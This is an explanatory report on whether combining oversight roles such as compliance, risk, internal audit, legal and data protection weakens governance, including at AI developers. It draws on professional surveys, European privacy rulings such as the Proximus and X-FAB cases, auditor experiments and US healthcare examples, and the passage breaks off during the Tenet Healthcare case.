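# Dual-hatted oversight roles: does combining compliance functions weaken AI safety governance?

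## What oversight functions do and how they get combined

Dual-hatting means giving one person or team two roles, at least one of which is an oversight role that checks or limits what the rest of the organisation does. For example, a finance chief may also run compliance, or the head of internal audit may also run risk management. Regulators and professional bodies have long argued over which of these combinations do harm. The same argument now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which write many of their own safety rules and choose the people who enforce them.

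Suppose one of these companies has a rule that nobody may release a new model until testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The employee who wrote the rule can also approve exceptions to it, and approves one when the tests run late and a launch date is close. A month later an engineer complains that the release broke the rule, and company procedure sends the complaint to that same employee. The employee may be honest, probably knows the rule better than anyone, and may have had a sound reason for the exception. But the employee must now judge their own decision, and the engineer has nobody else to tell. Some of the same questions arise with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out that company's policy on severe risks from its models.

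### Five functions and three lines

Risk management staff work out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and how much risk the company is willing to accept. Compliance staff turn laws and the company's own commitments into policies, train people in them, run the misconduct hotline and investigate reports. Lawyers advise on what the law permits and defend the company when someone accuses it of a breach. Privacy staff do compliance work for personal data. In the European Union, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance with privacy law and may not take on tasks that conflict with that role. Internal auditors test whether everyone else's controls work and give the board an independent opinion, known as assurance.

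Oversight functions are usually described with the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article from a risk-software company, recounts that Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already had "three lines of defence". A 2013 IIA paper spread the model worldwide, the Basel Committee added it to its governance principles for banks in 2015, and the IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version dates from July 8, 2026. Its main audience is the board, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

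*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the updated statement for clients of an accounting firm. First-line staff run the company's activities and own the associated risks. Second-line specialists offer expertise, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, assesses how well the other two are working, makes no management decisions and reports to the board.

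In the biological-weapons example, the first line is the team that trains and releases the model. Its engineers run the tests, repair the safeguards if the results are bad, and certify that testing is complete. The second line is a risk team that sets the rules for testing and decides which results count as alarming. Its members read the results and argue with a release manager who wants to call a borderline score a pass. The third line is a team of auditors. Months later, they check the records of, say, ten releases to see whether each test came before the launch, the risk team read the results, and every exception had a reason. They report their findings to the board but don't help set the threshold, because they would then be auditing their own decision.

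The employee with the three powers spans all of these roles. Writing the rule is second-line work. Granting an exception is close to a first-line decision because it lets the release go ahead. Ruling on the complaint is a small assurance task.

The model doesn't forbid this. The IIA asks for safeguards when a head of audit takes on second-line duties, and leaves the choice to the company. The Society for Corporate Governance is a body of corporate secretaries and general counsel. Its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) urged the IIA to keep that flexibility, arguing that companies distribute and combine these roles in many ways. The letter also warned that overlap can lead to self-review and unclear roles, and should not be treated as the default. Protecht's writer calls the final safeguards sensible but doubts that they resolve every concern about self-review and accountability.

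GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* describes another objection, from a critic who says the new text no longer gives clear examples of second-line functions. The critic says this makes it unclear where information security or quality assurance belongs, since many such teams both do operational work and advise on it. Safety researchers at an AI company are hard to place for the same reason, because they often build the safeguards, which is first-line work, and then advise on whether the safeguards are good enough.

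### Five kinds of combination

The most obvious conflict arises when one person holds both an oversight role and a business role. Many chief compliance officers at US investment advisers have a second executive title, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026). A compliance officer who is also chief operating officer gains when the firm grows quickly and cheaply, but has to slow some of that growth. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a head of research who also decides whether the research is safe enough to continue.

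Combining oversight with legal defence is a subtler case. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026) presents the legal chief as the natural centre for compliance, ethics and privacy. But a lawyer's job is to protect the company, often in confidence, while a compliance officer may have to tell a regulator what went wrong. SAI360's *2025 Healthcare Compliance Benchmark Report* (2025), a vendor's survey analysed by a former US health department inspector general, argues that counsel is "not in a position to promptly disclose potential legal violations".

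One person may also hold two second-line posts, such as risk and compliance, or privacy and AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Privacy Governance Report* describes chief privacy officers taking on such additional duties. Hospitals often combine privacy with information security, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The changing role of chief privacy officers* gives the example of UChicago Medicine, which made its privacy leader chief information and privacy officer in 2024. Neither job involves running the business or auditing the other, so the conflict of interest is milder. The more likely problems are too little time, missing skills, or the loss of a colleague who would have disagreed.

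Auditors worry most about combining the second line with the third, but the combination is common, according to the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a worldwide survey of audit and risk staff. When Compliance Chief 360 published *Can Chief Compliance Officers Wear Multiple Hats?*, Scott McAdams was chief audit, compliance and risk officer of the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas City. Defenders of such posts told the magazine that compliance staff only set policy and operating units carry it out, so auditors under the same chief never audit themselves. Peter Brady of the consulting firm RSM disagreed, because much of a compliance job is executive work, such as changing policies when regulations change. Brady seems to have the stronger argument, since an auditor who reviews the compliance programme is reviewing policies that belong to the auditor's own boss.

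The remaining kind, in which the person who writes the rules also judges compliance with them, is the opening case, and it can occur within a single job. A "head of safety" who drafts the policy, interprets it, grants exceptions and rules on alleged breaches has only one title, so a survey that counts titles will miss the combination.

A single post can combine oversight functions in several ways. At the Belgian telecom operator Proximus, which the national privacy regulator fined in 2020, the data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

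### One person, one department, one boss

"Combined" can refer to three arrangements that handle disagreements between oversight functions differently. If one person holds both posts, that person has to resolve any conflict between them alone. If a company merges two departments, their staff can still disagree, but one chief decides what goes to the board. If two officers share a boss, they keep separate jobs and can object openly, but the same executive sets their pay and may control their access to the board.

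A company can fit more than one description. McAdams held a combined post, but different people ran audit and compliance day to day under a shared boss, and each area reported its own items to the board's audit committee. At Lee Health, a Florida hospital system described in the same article, one vice president oversaw compliance and internal audit, but the two groups kept separate work plans and wrote separate reports for the board.

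Much of the evidence on "combined" compliance and legal work is about the two functions reporting to the same boss. Compliance Week's *Inside the Mind* survey for 2025 found that compliance chiefs report to the general counsel or legal department more often than to any other executive. In US healthcare, federal guidance says compliance officers should report to the chief executive. SAI360 found that 48% did and 19% reported to legal counsel.

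Auditors see little need to share a manager with the second line. IIA Europe's *EU Mini Benchmark* asked them to rate, from 1 to 3, the requirements for good coordination between the two. Regular coordination meetings scored between 2.52 and 2.80 depending on the sector, and "a joint manager" scored between 1.16 and 1.45.

### How common combined posts are

The recent surveys come from professional bodies, vendors and consultancies that polled their own members, clients and contacts.

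| Survey and sponsors | Date and sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Association of Corporate Counsel, with FTI Consulting | Sept–Nov 2025; 1,049 legal chiefs, 43 countries | 64% oversee compliance |
| Investment Adviser Association, with ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting | April–May 2026; 411 US adviser firms | About 60% of compliance chiefs hold another post |
| IIA's research foundation, with Baker Tilly and Wolters Kluwer | Sept–Nov 2025; 3,070 audit and risk staff answered | 32% say their head of audit has second-line duties |
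| IIA Europe | May 2026; 285 members of European institutes | 38% combine head of audit with second-line duties |
| IAPP | 2024; 671 privacy professionals | 69% of chief privacy officers also took on AI governance |

In the same survey, 41% of legal chiefs oversee ethics, 40% oversee privacy and 35% oversee risk (Morrison, 2026, *Chief Legal Officer / General Counsel Benchmarking*).

The share of investment advisers' compliance chiefs who hold more than one post changed little between 2024 and 2025. It was 59% in ACA Group's *2024 Investment Management Compliance Testing Survey* (2024) and 63% in the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2025), which sampled 577 firms according to ThinkAdvisor's *5 hottest compliance topics of 2025* (2025). Accounts of the 2026 edition differ on which second posts compliance chiefs hold. The sponsors' press release reports that 19% are also chief financial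 officers. A-Team Insight's *AI Expands Buy-Side Compliance Remit as Resources Remain Flat* reports 19% for chief operating officers and 12% for chief financial officers. Both report that 17% are also general counsel. Most of the firms are small, and two-fifths of those responding in 2025 had between 11 and 50 employees, so the figures are a poor guide to an AI developer with thousands of staff.

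The sector split in the European poll is more relevant to AI. Outside finance and government, 59% of respondents combined the audit role with second-line duties, compared with 26% in the public sector and 17% in finance. IIA Europe did not test these differences for statistical significance and calls them indicative. But the gap is large, and regulation probably explains much of it, since rules for banks and similar firms often require independent testing of compliance. Those rules don't cover AI developers, so respondents outside finance and government are the closer comparison.

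Combined oversight roles also seem to be spreading. In North America, 34% of audit heads were responsible for their company's risk management programme by 2025. In the worldwide IIA survey, 39% of respondents said audit and risk had moved closer together over the past five years, and 60% expected them to do so over the next five. AI oversight is also being added to existing functions. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), written with the software company Credo AI, reports that AI governance is or will be an additional responsibility for the privacy function at 57% of organisations, legal at 55%, and product development and internal audit at 25% each. Giving it to product development combines oversight with a business role. If internal audit takes it on, the people who should later assess the AI controls may have helped run them.

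### Why companies combine the posts

The most obvious reason for combining oversight roles is money. Aaron Pinnick of ACA Group told A-Team Insight that compliance budgets and staffing at investment advisers have stayed broadly flat for five or six years, while new duties have been added on AI, privacy, cybersecurity and vendors. Each new duty goes to existing staff. In US healthcare, two-thirds of SAI360's survey respondents expected no change in resources for 2025, though most reported wider responsibilities.

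Company size also matters. A company with a one-person risk team can hardly fill a separate post for every kind of oversight, and 19% of companies in the IIA survey had a team that small. About 10% of the advisers surveyed in 2026 had no dedicated compliance employee or had outsourced the top compliance post. Trained people are also hard to find. SAI360 reports that replacing a member of a healthcare compliance office often takes up to six months, and someone else has to cover the work in the meantime.

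Other companies combine oversight functions because the jobs overlap. Auditors already review much of what compliance does, and a business manager may face similar questions from several overseers who each use a different framework. Brady, the RSM consultant who wants audit kept separate, concedes that separate inquiries may miss information. McAdams argued that combining every area meant the insurer could do a single risk assessment and design its controls around all of its risks together.

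A company may also combine two oversight functions to avoid a different combination. Navistar, a truck manufacturer, put internal audit and compliance under one vice president, partly to make better use of staff. Compliance Chief 360 also mentions the worry that a legal department in charge of compliance would defend the conduct it was supposed to police. The move avoided combining oversight with legal defence but mixed the second and third lines, and the vice president planned to have an outside firm assess the compliance function.

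### What a combination can cost and bring

Three things are at risk. The first is *independence*, the freedom to reach a judgement and report it without a personal stake in the answer. The IIA's draft of the 2026 model tied independence to reporting lines, control over what to examine, full access to information and protection from retaliation. The employee who granted the exception could have all four and still lack independence on that complaint, because their stake comes from having made the earlier decision.

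It is hard to learn from the people involved how often independence suffers in practice. In the IIA survey, 80% said that no shared responsibilities at their organisation threatened the independence of audit, and the IIA concluded that the danger is limited in practice. But only 32% of respondents had a head of audit with second-line duties, so many of the 80% may work at organisations that share few responsibilities.

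*Expertise* means the knowledge a job requires and the time to apply it. A privacy lawyer who takes on AI safety may have no conflict of interest and still be unable to tell a good biological-risk test from a bad one. *Escalation* means passing a concern up to the board or out to a regulator. An engineer who can go to a risk officer or a compliance officer has two escalation routes. If one person holds both posts, the engineer has only one, and it is useless for a complaint about that person.

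Combining roles can, however, improve *information*, because someone who sees the test results, complaints and exceptions together can notice a pattern that three separate officers would each see only a third of. In the IIA survey, 90% of respondents named some benefit from coordination between the second and third lines, most often better coverage of risks (28%) or less duplicated work (26%). This is limited support for combining roles, because separate officers can coordinate by meeting and sharing records. Where audit and risk were separate functions, respondents said the two carried out only 8% to 13% of the listed activities jointly, and most of the sharing took place between people who kept their own jobs.

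*Authority* is the standing to get answers from executives and to have a refusal upheld. A combined post can provide authority that meetings cannot. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey, 79% of chief legal officers almost always attend board meetings. Only half of the healthcare compliance officers in SAI360's survey belong to the executive leadership team, and a third take an active part in meetings that set business strategy. A compliance officer who is also the chief legal officer is therefore more likely to be present while a decision is still open, but must also defend the company if the decision turns out badly.

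## Reviewing one's own work: data protection officers and internal auditors

Two professions have detailed rules on self-review, the problem of judging work that one designed, approved or carried out oneself. The EU bans data protection officers (DPOs) from taking on conflicting tasks. Internal auditors may take on such tasks, but their professional standards then require someone else to do the audit.

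### How an honest reviewer goes wrong

Suppose the employee in the biological-weapons example approved the exception in March because the tests were late and an older version of the model had passed them. In April the engineer complains, and the employee has to decide whether the exception was justified.

The employee starts by recalling what they knew in March. They wrote down their reasons for approving and repeated them to colleagues, so they remember those reasons more easily than the doubts they set aside. Then they read the late test results, which are borderline. A newcomer would ask whether the results show that the release was unsafe. The employee has already told the release team that it was safe, so they are more likely to ask whether the results can be reconciled with that. If they uphold the complaint, they will also have to tell the board that they made a mistake about a severe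 risk. Memory, commitment and reputation all bias the employee towards rejecting the complaint, even if they are honest.

Some errors have nothing to do with bias. If the employee didn't know in March that testers had tried the older model only in English, they probably don't know it in April either. A different reviewer might know it, so a second opinion would help even if the employee were perfectly fair.

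*The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) treats auditors' review of their own work as a problem of memory and bias. Pressure from superiors is a different problem, and is also common. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (2015), more than half of North American heads of audit said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. An auditor can recognise, refuse and report such an order, but self-review involves no order, and the reviewer may not notice anything wrong. A direct line to the board therefore protects against pressure much better than against self-review.

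### The Proximus decision

When the telecoms operator Proximus invited self-employed customers to switch to electronic invoices, it selected the wrong email addresses and sent some invitations, and later some invoices, to people its database listed only as administrative or technical contacts. Belgium's privacy regulator investigated how the company had handled the leak, then questioned whether its data protection officer (DPO) could also be its director of audit, risk and compliance. The ruling, the Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 18/2020* (2020), does not name the company, but *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, identifies it as Proximus.

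The Litigation Chamber, the panel that decided the case, rejected most of the accusations made by the regulator's inspectors. It found no failure to cooperate with the investigation or to document leaks. The inspectors had also objected that the company merely informed its DPO of how risky each leak was, without asking for the DPO's view. The Chamber agreed that merely informing a DPO after the event would leave the DPO without a real role. But it accepted that in practice the Proximus DPO analysed the risk independently and gave advice before the business team settled the rating. The DPO was only informed of the final decision, and the Chamber thought this correct because a DPO should advise on a decision without sharing responsibility for it.

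On the remaining issue, the conflict of interest, Proximus argued that its audit, risk and compliance departments were advisory and could not decide how the company used personal data, so their director could not either. Defenders of combined audit and compliance posts make much the same argument. Proximus also pointed to a DPO charter that its audit committee had approved in July 2019, after the regulator began asking questions.

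The Chamber answered that a department can advise the rest of the company and still use personal data itself, and that its head is responsible for that use. For example, someone has to decide how long the compliance department keeps misconduct reports and whose emails the auditors may search. At Proximus, the person who made these decisions also had to check them as DPO, so none of the three departments had an independent privacy check.

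The Chamber's other objection was that employees must be able to approach a DPO in confidence, while an internal audit can establish facts that lead to someone's dismissal. Proximus replied that its head of audit neither evaluated individual employees nor made decisions about them. The Chamber still concluded that the combination might leave staff without sufficient guarantees of confidentiality. An employee who wants to ask whether the company may read private messages has reason to hesitate if the DPO also runs investigations, even if someone else decides on dismissals.

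The Chamber gave Proximus three months to end the conflict and fined it €50,000. It called the breach serious though unintentional, noting that the company held data on millions of people and that clear guidance had been available since December 2016. The fine was the Belgian regulator's largest up to then, according to Global Compliance News' *Belgium DPA decisions on DPO requirements* (2020). It was still tiny for a company with a 2019 turnover of €3.9 billion. The law allows fines of up to 2% of turnover for this kind of breach, or about €78 million for Proximus.

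The Chamber objected to the structure and did not find that the officer had misjudged any leak or softened any advice. The inspectors had noticed that Proximus rated the risk of every leak in the previous year as low or negligible, a pattern a weak reviewer might produce, but the Chamber found no violation on that point. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often such a structure does damage.

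### The test in X-FAB Dresden

Article 38(6) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a data protection officer (DPO) "fulfil other tasks and duties" if the organisation ensures they cause no conflict of interests. The article doesn't define a conflict, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did so in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). The case concerned a German employee who chaired his company's works council, the elected body that represents staff. In 2015 X-FAB and its sister companies also made him their DPO, then removed him in December 2017 at the request of a regional privacy regulator. He sued to keep the post and won in two courts before the case reached Germany's Federal Labour Court, which asked the CJEU what counts as a conflict.

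The CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other jobs in the same organisation. But the officer may not have tasks that lead them to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the law requires the officer to review those objectives and methods independently. National courts must decide this case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal policies.

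The German court then ruled for the company, as the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023) explains. A works council decides which employee data to demand from the employer and how to use them, and its chair represents it in carrying out those decisions, so one person can't normally be both chair and DPO. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could serve as DPO. A works council isn't part of management and often opposes it. The conflict came from the chair's part in decisions about employee data, and it would have existed even if the chair didn't care about the company's profits.

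A head of human resources fails the test, because the job includes deciding what the company records about its staff and why. European regulators' 2016 guidelines had already listed this post as a likely conflict, along with chief executive, head of marketing and head of IT.

A *head of compliance who runs the misconduct hotline* fails the conflict-of-interest test for data protection officers, at least for the hotline, because this person decides what the reporting form asks and who may read the answers. Under the Belgian regulator's reasoning, heading the department is enough to disqualify the person entirely. A company could reply that the CJEU asked for a case-by-case assessment, and that someone else could review the hotline while the officer monitored everything else. The CJEU didn't settle whether that arrangement is allowed. The reply is plausible if the hotline is the only system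 the officer controls, but gets weaker with each system added.

The test depends on who decides how data are used, so a company lawyer who drafts privacy clauses for supplier contracts may well pass if other people decide what data the suppliers receive. Yet as DPO, this lawyer might have to review their own work by judging whether those clauses protect customers. The CJEU also barred tasks that "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO", and a strict court could use this broader wording against the lawyer. The 2016 guidelines include one limit for lawyers, a conflict that arises if an external DPO represents the organisation in court in a privacy case.

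### Fines and the European survey

Before the CJEU ruled, national regulators had reached similar conclusions in a series of cases, as the law firm Matheson notes in *Two hats many clashes*. The IAPP's *The most iconic DPA decisions on DPOs* (2023) describes the German fine in the table below, and Mondaq's *Conflict of Interest and the Data Protection Officer under the GDPR* describes the others.

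| Country | Date | What the regulator objected to | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | September 2022 | Managing director as DPO | €525,000 |
| Italy | April 2024 | DPO of a public body held several other key posts and had too little time | €6,000 |
| Austria | Published January 2025 | Managing director of a COVID-19 testing laboratory as DPO | €5,000 |
| Estonia | January 2025 | Management board member as DPO, found after a data breach | €85,000, of which €5,000 for the conflict |
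| Poland | January 2025 | Toyota Bank placed its DPO under the IT security director and failed to document profiling | €132,000 |
| Norway | March 2025 | Telenor failed to ensure its DPO's independence, address conflicts or provide a direct line to top management | About $380,000 |
| Croatia | Published 2025 | Company's procurator, a key decision-maker, as DPO | €12,000 |
| Croatia | Published 2025 | Director as DPO, plus misclassified personal data | €40,000 |

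Most of these cases are easy because the person who ran the business was also supposed to monitor it. Several fines also covered other breaches, so their size is weak evidence of how seriously regulators take the conflict alone. Proximus is the more useful precedent for combining oversight functions, because the officer's other posts were also oversight roles.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators cooperate, looked for conflicts more systematically. In 2023, 25 regulators investigated the position of DPOs for the EDPB's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), most of them with a common questionnaire. They received 15,108 replies from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. In the median country, 17% of respondents said the DPO took part in decisions about how the organisation used personal data, which is close to what the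 CJEU ruled out. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said the DPO belonged to top management. Up to 15 regulators reported likely conflicts of interest or risks to DPOs' independence.

Other tasks in the questionnaire are harder to classify. About 45% of respondents said that their DPO developed the organisation's data protection processes, and a similar share said that the DPO drafted or negotiated contracts. More than a third said that the DPO drafted or carried out data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation must study possible harm before high-risk uses of data. Under the GDPR, the DPO's role is to advise on these assessments and monitor how the organisation performs them. A DPO who writes one therefore has to monitor their own work, even if they make no decisions about the data.

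These figures could be too low. Organisations supplied most of the answers and had an interest in appearing compliant, and the EDPB noted that answers were more favourable in formal investigations than in mass anonymous surveys. Replies about retaliation have a similar problem. Depending on the country, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. The EDPB suggested that conflicts of interest might have lowered this number. A DPO who helped to make a decision is less likely to object to it, and so gives management less reason to retaliate.

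### When the privacy officer also runs AI governance

Many of the chief privacy officers in the IAPP's survey had taken on AI governance, but chief privacy officer is an executive post. A data protection officer must monitor independently, so putting one in charge of the AI programme raises a legal question as well as one of workload.

EU regulators want DPOs to understand AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, listed algorithmic systems among the things a DPO should know about in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). The EDPB advised organisations to train DPOs in AI legislation where relevant to their work, and concluded that its guidelines should account for new roles DPOs might acquire under EU digital laws. Professional bodies have been more worried. CEDPO (2022), a confederation of European data protection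 organisations, warned while the EU's AI Act was still a draft that new laws might burden an already demanding role.

*AI Officer and DPO*, by the EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers' associations, distinguishes two jobs that share the title "AI officer". One promotes rapid adoption of AI, and the other enforces caution and compliance. The federation argues that a person who holds both jobs has a conflict of interest and will in practice neglect one of them. If so, separating the AI officer from the DPO isn't enough to prevent conflicts of interest, because the AI officer's post may already combine a business role with oversight.

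To apply the X-FAB test, suppose a company wants to use a chatbot that draws on customers' complaint records. If the DPO chairs the committee that approves the chatbot, the DPO helps decide what those records are used for and can't then review that decision independently. If the DPO instead gives a written opinion and another executive decides, the arrangement resembles the one the Belgian regulator approved for Proximus's leak assessments.

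The test applies only to personal data. It would not stop a DPO from deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as the decision didn't also settle how the company used personal data. Self-review would be just as much of a problem if the DPO later had to investigate that decision, but Article 38(6) would apply only if the extra task interfered with the DPO's privacy work.

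### Experiments on auditors who helped build what they audit

Court rulings can't show whether people really judge their own work more leniently. Researchers have tested this on internal auditors, with mixed results.

Research on decision-making had suggested that auditors who help design a control system may be reluctant to find fault with it. Church and Schneider, in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, found instead that auditors who had taken part in the design remained objective. This is the best evidence here against strict rules, but an experiment can hardly reproduce the months of work and the reputation that an auditor invests in a real system. If those cause the bias, an experiment will understate it.

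De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011), in *Internal audit involvement in enterprise risk management*, studied a later stage, when the auditor has to report a problem. They gave internal auditors a case in which risk management procedures had broken down, and varied how involved internal audit had been in the company's risk management and how close it was to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing. Auditors were less willing to report the breakdown to the committee when internal audit had been highly involved. A strong relationship with the committee made no significant difference to their willingness.

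These two findings can both be true, because an auditor may see the fault in a system they helped to build and still hesitate to tell the board. If so, asking auditors whether they can remain objective, as the IIA's surveys do, will miss part of the problem. The result on audit committees also matters for the design of safeguards, because companies often defend combined posts by pointing to the holder's good access to the board. Access makes it easier to report a problem, but a reluctant holder may not use it.

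*The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* reports two experiments on a related bias, loyalty to the side one advises. Auditors estimated how likely it was that a company's inventory had become obsolete. Some advised a buyer, who would pay less if the inventory were obsolete, and others advised a seller, who would receive less. Internal auditors rated obsolescence as more likely when they worked for the buyer, while external auditors gave similar estimates for both sides. None of the participants was reviewing their own decision, so this is only indirect evidence on self-review, though an auditor who has spent a year helping to build a control may feel a similar loyalty to it.

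In all these studies, auditors judged invented cases with nothing at stake for them, and the researchers measured opinions and intentions. The results support caution about combined roles but don't show how large the effect is in a real company.

### How auditors manage the problem

According to the IIA's older practice guide on independence, internal audit differs from compliance, risk management and other internal sources of assurance because it must follow professional standards of independence and objectivity. Internal auditors also have a practical reason to follow these standards, since external auditors consider their objectivity when deciding whether to rely on their work. A company that compromises that objectivity may have to pay outsiders to redo the work.

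The profession's current rules, the Global Internal Audit Standards, took effect in January 2025. They allow people to move into internal audit from elsewhere in the company, but presume that their objectivity is impaired for any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a safety-testing programme until June 2026 and then joined internal audit could not audit that programme until June 2027. If the audit team only gave advice on an activity, the head of audit must confirm that the advice didn't impair objectivity and assign people to the later audit accordingly.

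A waiting period can't help when the head of audit is also the current head of compliance. The company must record the extra role and its safeguards in the audit team's charter, and the board must get its assurance on compliance from someone else, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. Navistar planned an outside assessment of this kind. If the extra role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during that role and for 12 months afterwards.

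The audit standards are more flexible than Article 38(6) of the GDPR, which makes the organisation remove the conflicting task or find another officer. The standards let the same person keep both posts and bar them only from reviewing their own work. That suits companies whose oversight staff have scarce skills, and the experiments don't show that the stricter approach would be better.

One weakness of the flexible system is that its waiting period works best against causes of bias that fade. After a year away, an auditor no longer defends the testing programme in daily meetings and has probably forgotten some of the arguments for it. Concern for reputation can last longer. If the company still uses a risk threshold that the auditor proposed three years ago, finding fault with it is still embarrassing. A company could deal with this by barring people from ever auditing rules they wrote, and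 keeping the 12-month wait for activities they only managed.

### Small organisations and outsourcing

Strict separation is hardest for organisations with few staff. In a firm of 20 people, the person who knows most about data protection may well be the IT manager, who can't be the DPO because they decide how the firm stores its data. A&L Goodbody's client briefing *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO's conflicting company roles* (2020) predicted that the Proximus decision would be "a particular headache for smaller organisations". In the EDPB's survey, twelve organisations admitted having no DPO although the law required one, and one explanation was that the DPO had quit and the organisation could not find a replacement.

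The law already addresses part of this objection. Many small firms don't need a DPO, since the duty covers public bodies and organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data. Those that do can share one with other organisations or hire one under a service contract. Sharing is common, and in the median country about a third of the DPOs surveyed worked for several organisations.

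Outsourcing the DPO role removes the conflict with an internal job, but it can create others. The EDPB reported that some law firms acted as a client's DPO while taking on conflicting work, such as representing the client in court in privacy cases. In another case, an external DPO served both a company and the contractor that handled its data, although the company has a legal duty to check the contractor. Several regulators worried that external DPOs took on too many clients to give each enough time. An external DPO also has a reason to avoid annoying the client, because the contract has to be renewed.

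The EDPS is stricter with EU institutions and accepts a shared DPO only as a justified exception. When a shared DPO has to advise on a data transfer between the two institutions they serve, the EDPS suggests that an assistant or the DPO of a third institution could assess the transfer instead. The privacy regulator in Thuringia, Germany, also allows a deputy to step in for some conflicts. But according to PPC Land's *Thuringia DPA says two data protection officers is one too many*, the regulator rejects two DPOs with equal authority because management could then choose which of them to consult on each issue.

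Handing individual cases to someone else is cheaper than hiring a separate officer and resembles what the audit standards require, but it works only if conflicts are occasional. The IT manager of the 20-person firm would have to hand over nearly every case, so that firm is better off with an outside DPO, despite the drawbacks. An AI developer with thousands of employees can't cite a shortage of staff in the same way, although it may have few people who understand a specialised safety test well enough to review it.

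## Defending the company and reporting on it: lawyers as compliance officers in US healthcare

Data protection officers and auditors have a conflict of interest when they have to judge their own earlier decisions. A general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, who also heads compliance can have a conflict without having made any of the decisions in question, because the lawyer has to protect the company and the compliance officer may have to report it to the government.

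The debate over whether a company's lawyer should also be its compliance officer is especially well documented in US healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and can punish false ones. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which investigates fraud in federal health programmes, has advised against combining the roles since 1998. It now forbids the combination in settlements with companies accused of fraud.

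### One overbilling discovery, two jobs

Suppose an analyst at a hospital checks 50 claims that one clinic sent to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In 20 of them, the clinic charged for a long consultation, but the doctor's notes describe a short one. The analyst estimates that Medicare has overpaid the hospital by about $4 million over three years.

A compliance officer would stop the faulty billing and find out its extent and cause. Other clinics may have made the same mistake, and it may have started more than three years ago. The cause could be poor training, or a manager who pressed doctors to choose the more expensive code. The officer would then tell the board, arrange repayment and probably recommend reporting the errors to the government.

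A general counsel has to consider that a prosecutor may accuse the hospital of fraud. Counsel would probably hire an outside law firm to run the inquiry, ask staff not to speculate in emails, and look for arguments that the billing rules were ambiguous. These are sensible steps, since a hospital accused of fraud is entitled to a defence.

The outside law firm matters because of *attorney-client privilege*, which lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even to a court. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the hospital would have to hand over the 50 claims and the doctors' notes if an investigator asked for them. But it might be able to withhold the law firm's memo saying that 20 of the claims were wrong and naming the manager who chose the code. An investigator who has never seen the memo has little reason to ask for those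 particular claims.

Neither officer can ignore the discovery. Federal law requires the hospital to return money it knows Medicare didn't owe, and a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. But someone has to decide how many years to examine, when an estimate is firm enough to count as knowledge, and how much to tell the government.

Under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against fraudulent bills, the hospital could owe three times the government's loss. A hospital that comes forward voluntarily may in some circumstances owe only twice the loss, according to HHS OIG's *Publication of the OIG Compliance Program Guidance for Hospitals* (1998). In this example, that is $12 million or $8 million, before other penalties. On these figures alone, silence would seem cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was below two-thirds. A careful lawyer would also weigh the risk of a whistleblower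 and of losing Medicare's business, and might well recommend disclosure. A compliance officer should press for disclosure even when silence has the lower expected cost.

Dartley (2014), in *The Combined Role of General Counsel and the Chief Compliance Officer*, describes the same split at investment firms. The compliance chief asks "how are we doing?", while the general counsel advances the firm's interests as far as the law allows, whatever the answer. With two people in the posts, the chief executive can hear both views. Burke, a law professor and compliance officer writing for the trade publisher Corporate Compliance Insights, thinks this is the main reason to separate them. A person who holds both posts settles the disagreement alone, and the chief executive may never learn of it.

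### From a footnote to a settlement term

In a footnote to the 1998 hospital guidance, the inspector general said there was "some risk" in putting compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief, and recommended separating the functions where a hospital's size and structure made it feasible. Smaller hospitals could add the compliance job to a manager's other duties. FindLaw's *OIG Issues Guidelines for Hospital Compliance Programs* nonetheless described this mild recommendation as one of the most controversial in the document, because compliance work outside the legal department would lose privilege.

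Five years later, a scandal at Tenet Healthcare, then the second-largest US hospital operator, drew public attention to the issue. In October 2002 the FBI raided Tenet's hospital in Redding, California, over allegations that two doctors had performed unnecessary heart procedures. Christi Sulzbach, who seems to have been both general counsel and chief compliance officer at the time, told investors on a conference call that the company would have independent specialists review the patients' records. Tenet then hired the consulting firm Mercer to help. In August 2003 the company agreed to pay $54 million to settle the allegations.

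Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, opened an investigation of Tenet in September 2003. He wrote that it didn't take "a pig farmer from Iowa to smell the stench of conflict" in Sulzbach's two posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet’s Top Legal Counsel Resigns*. Sulzbach announced her resignation later that month, saying she had become a focal point for the company's critics.

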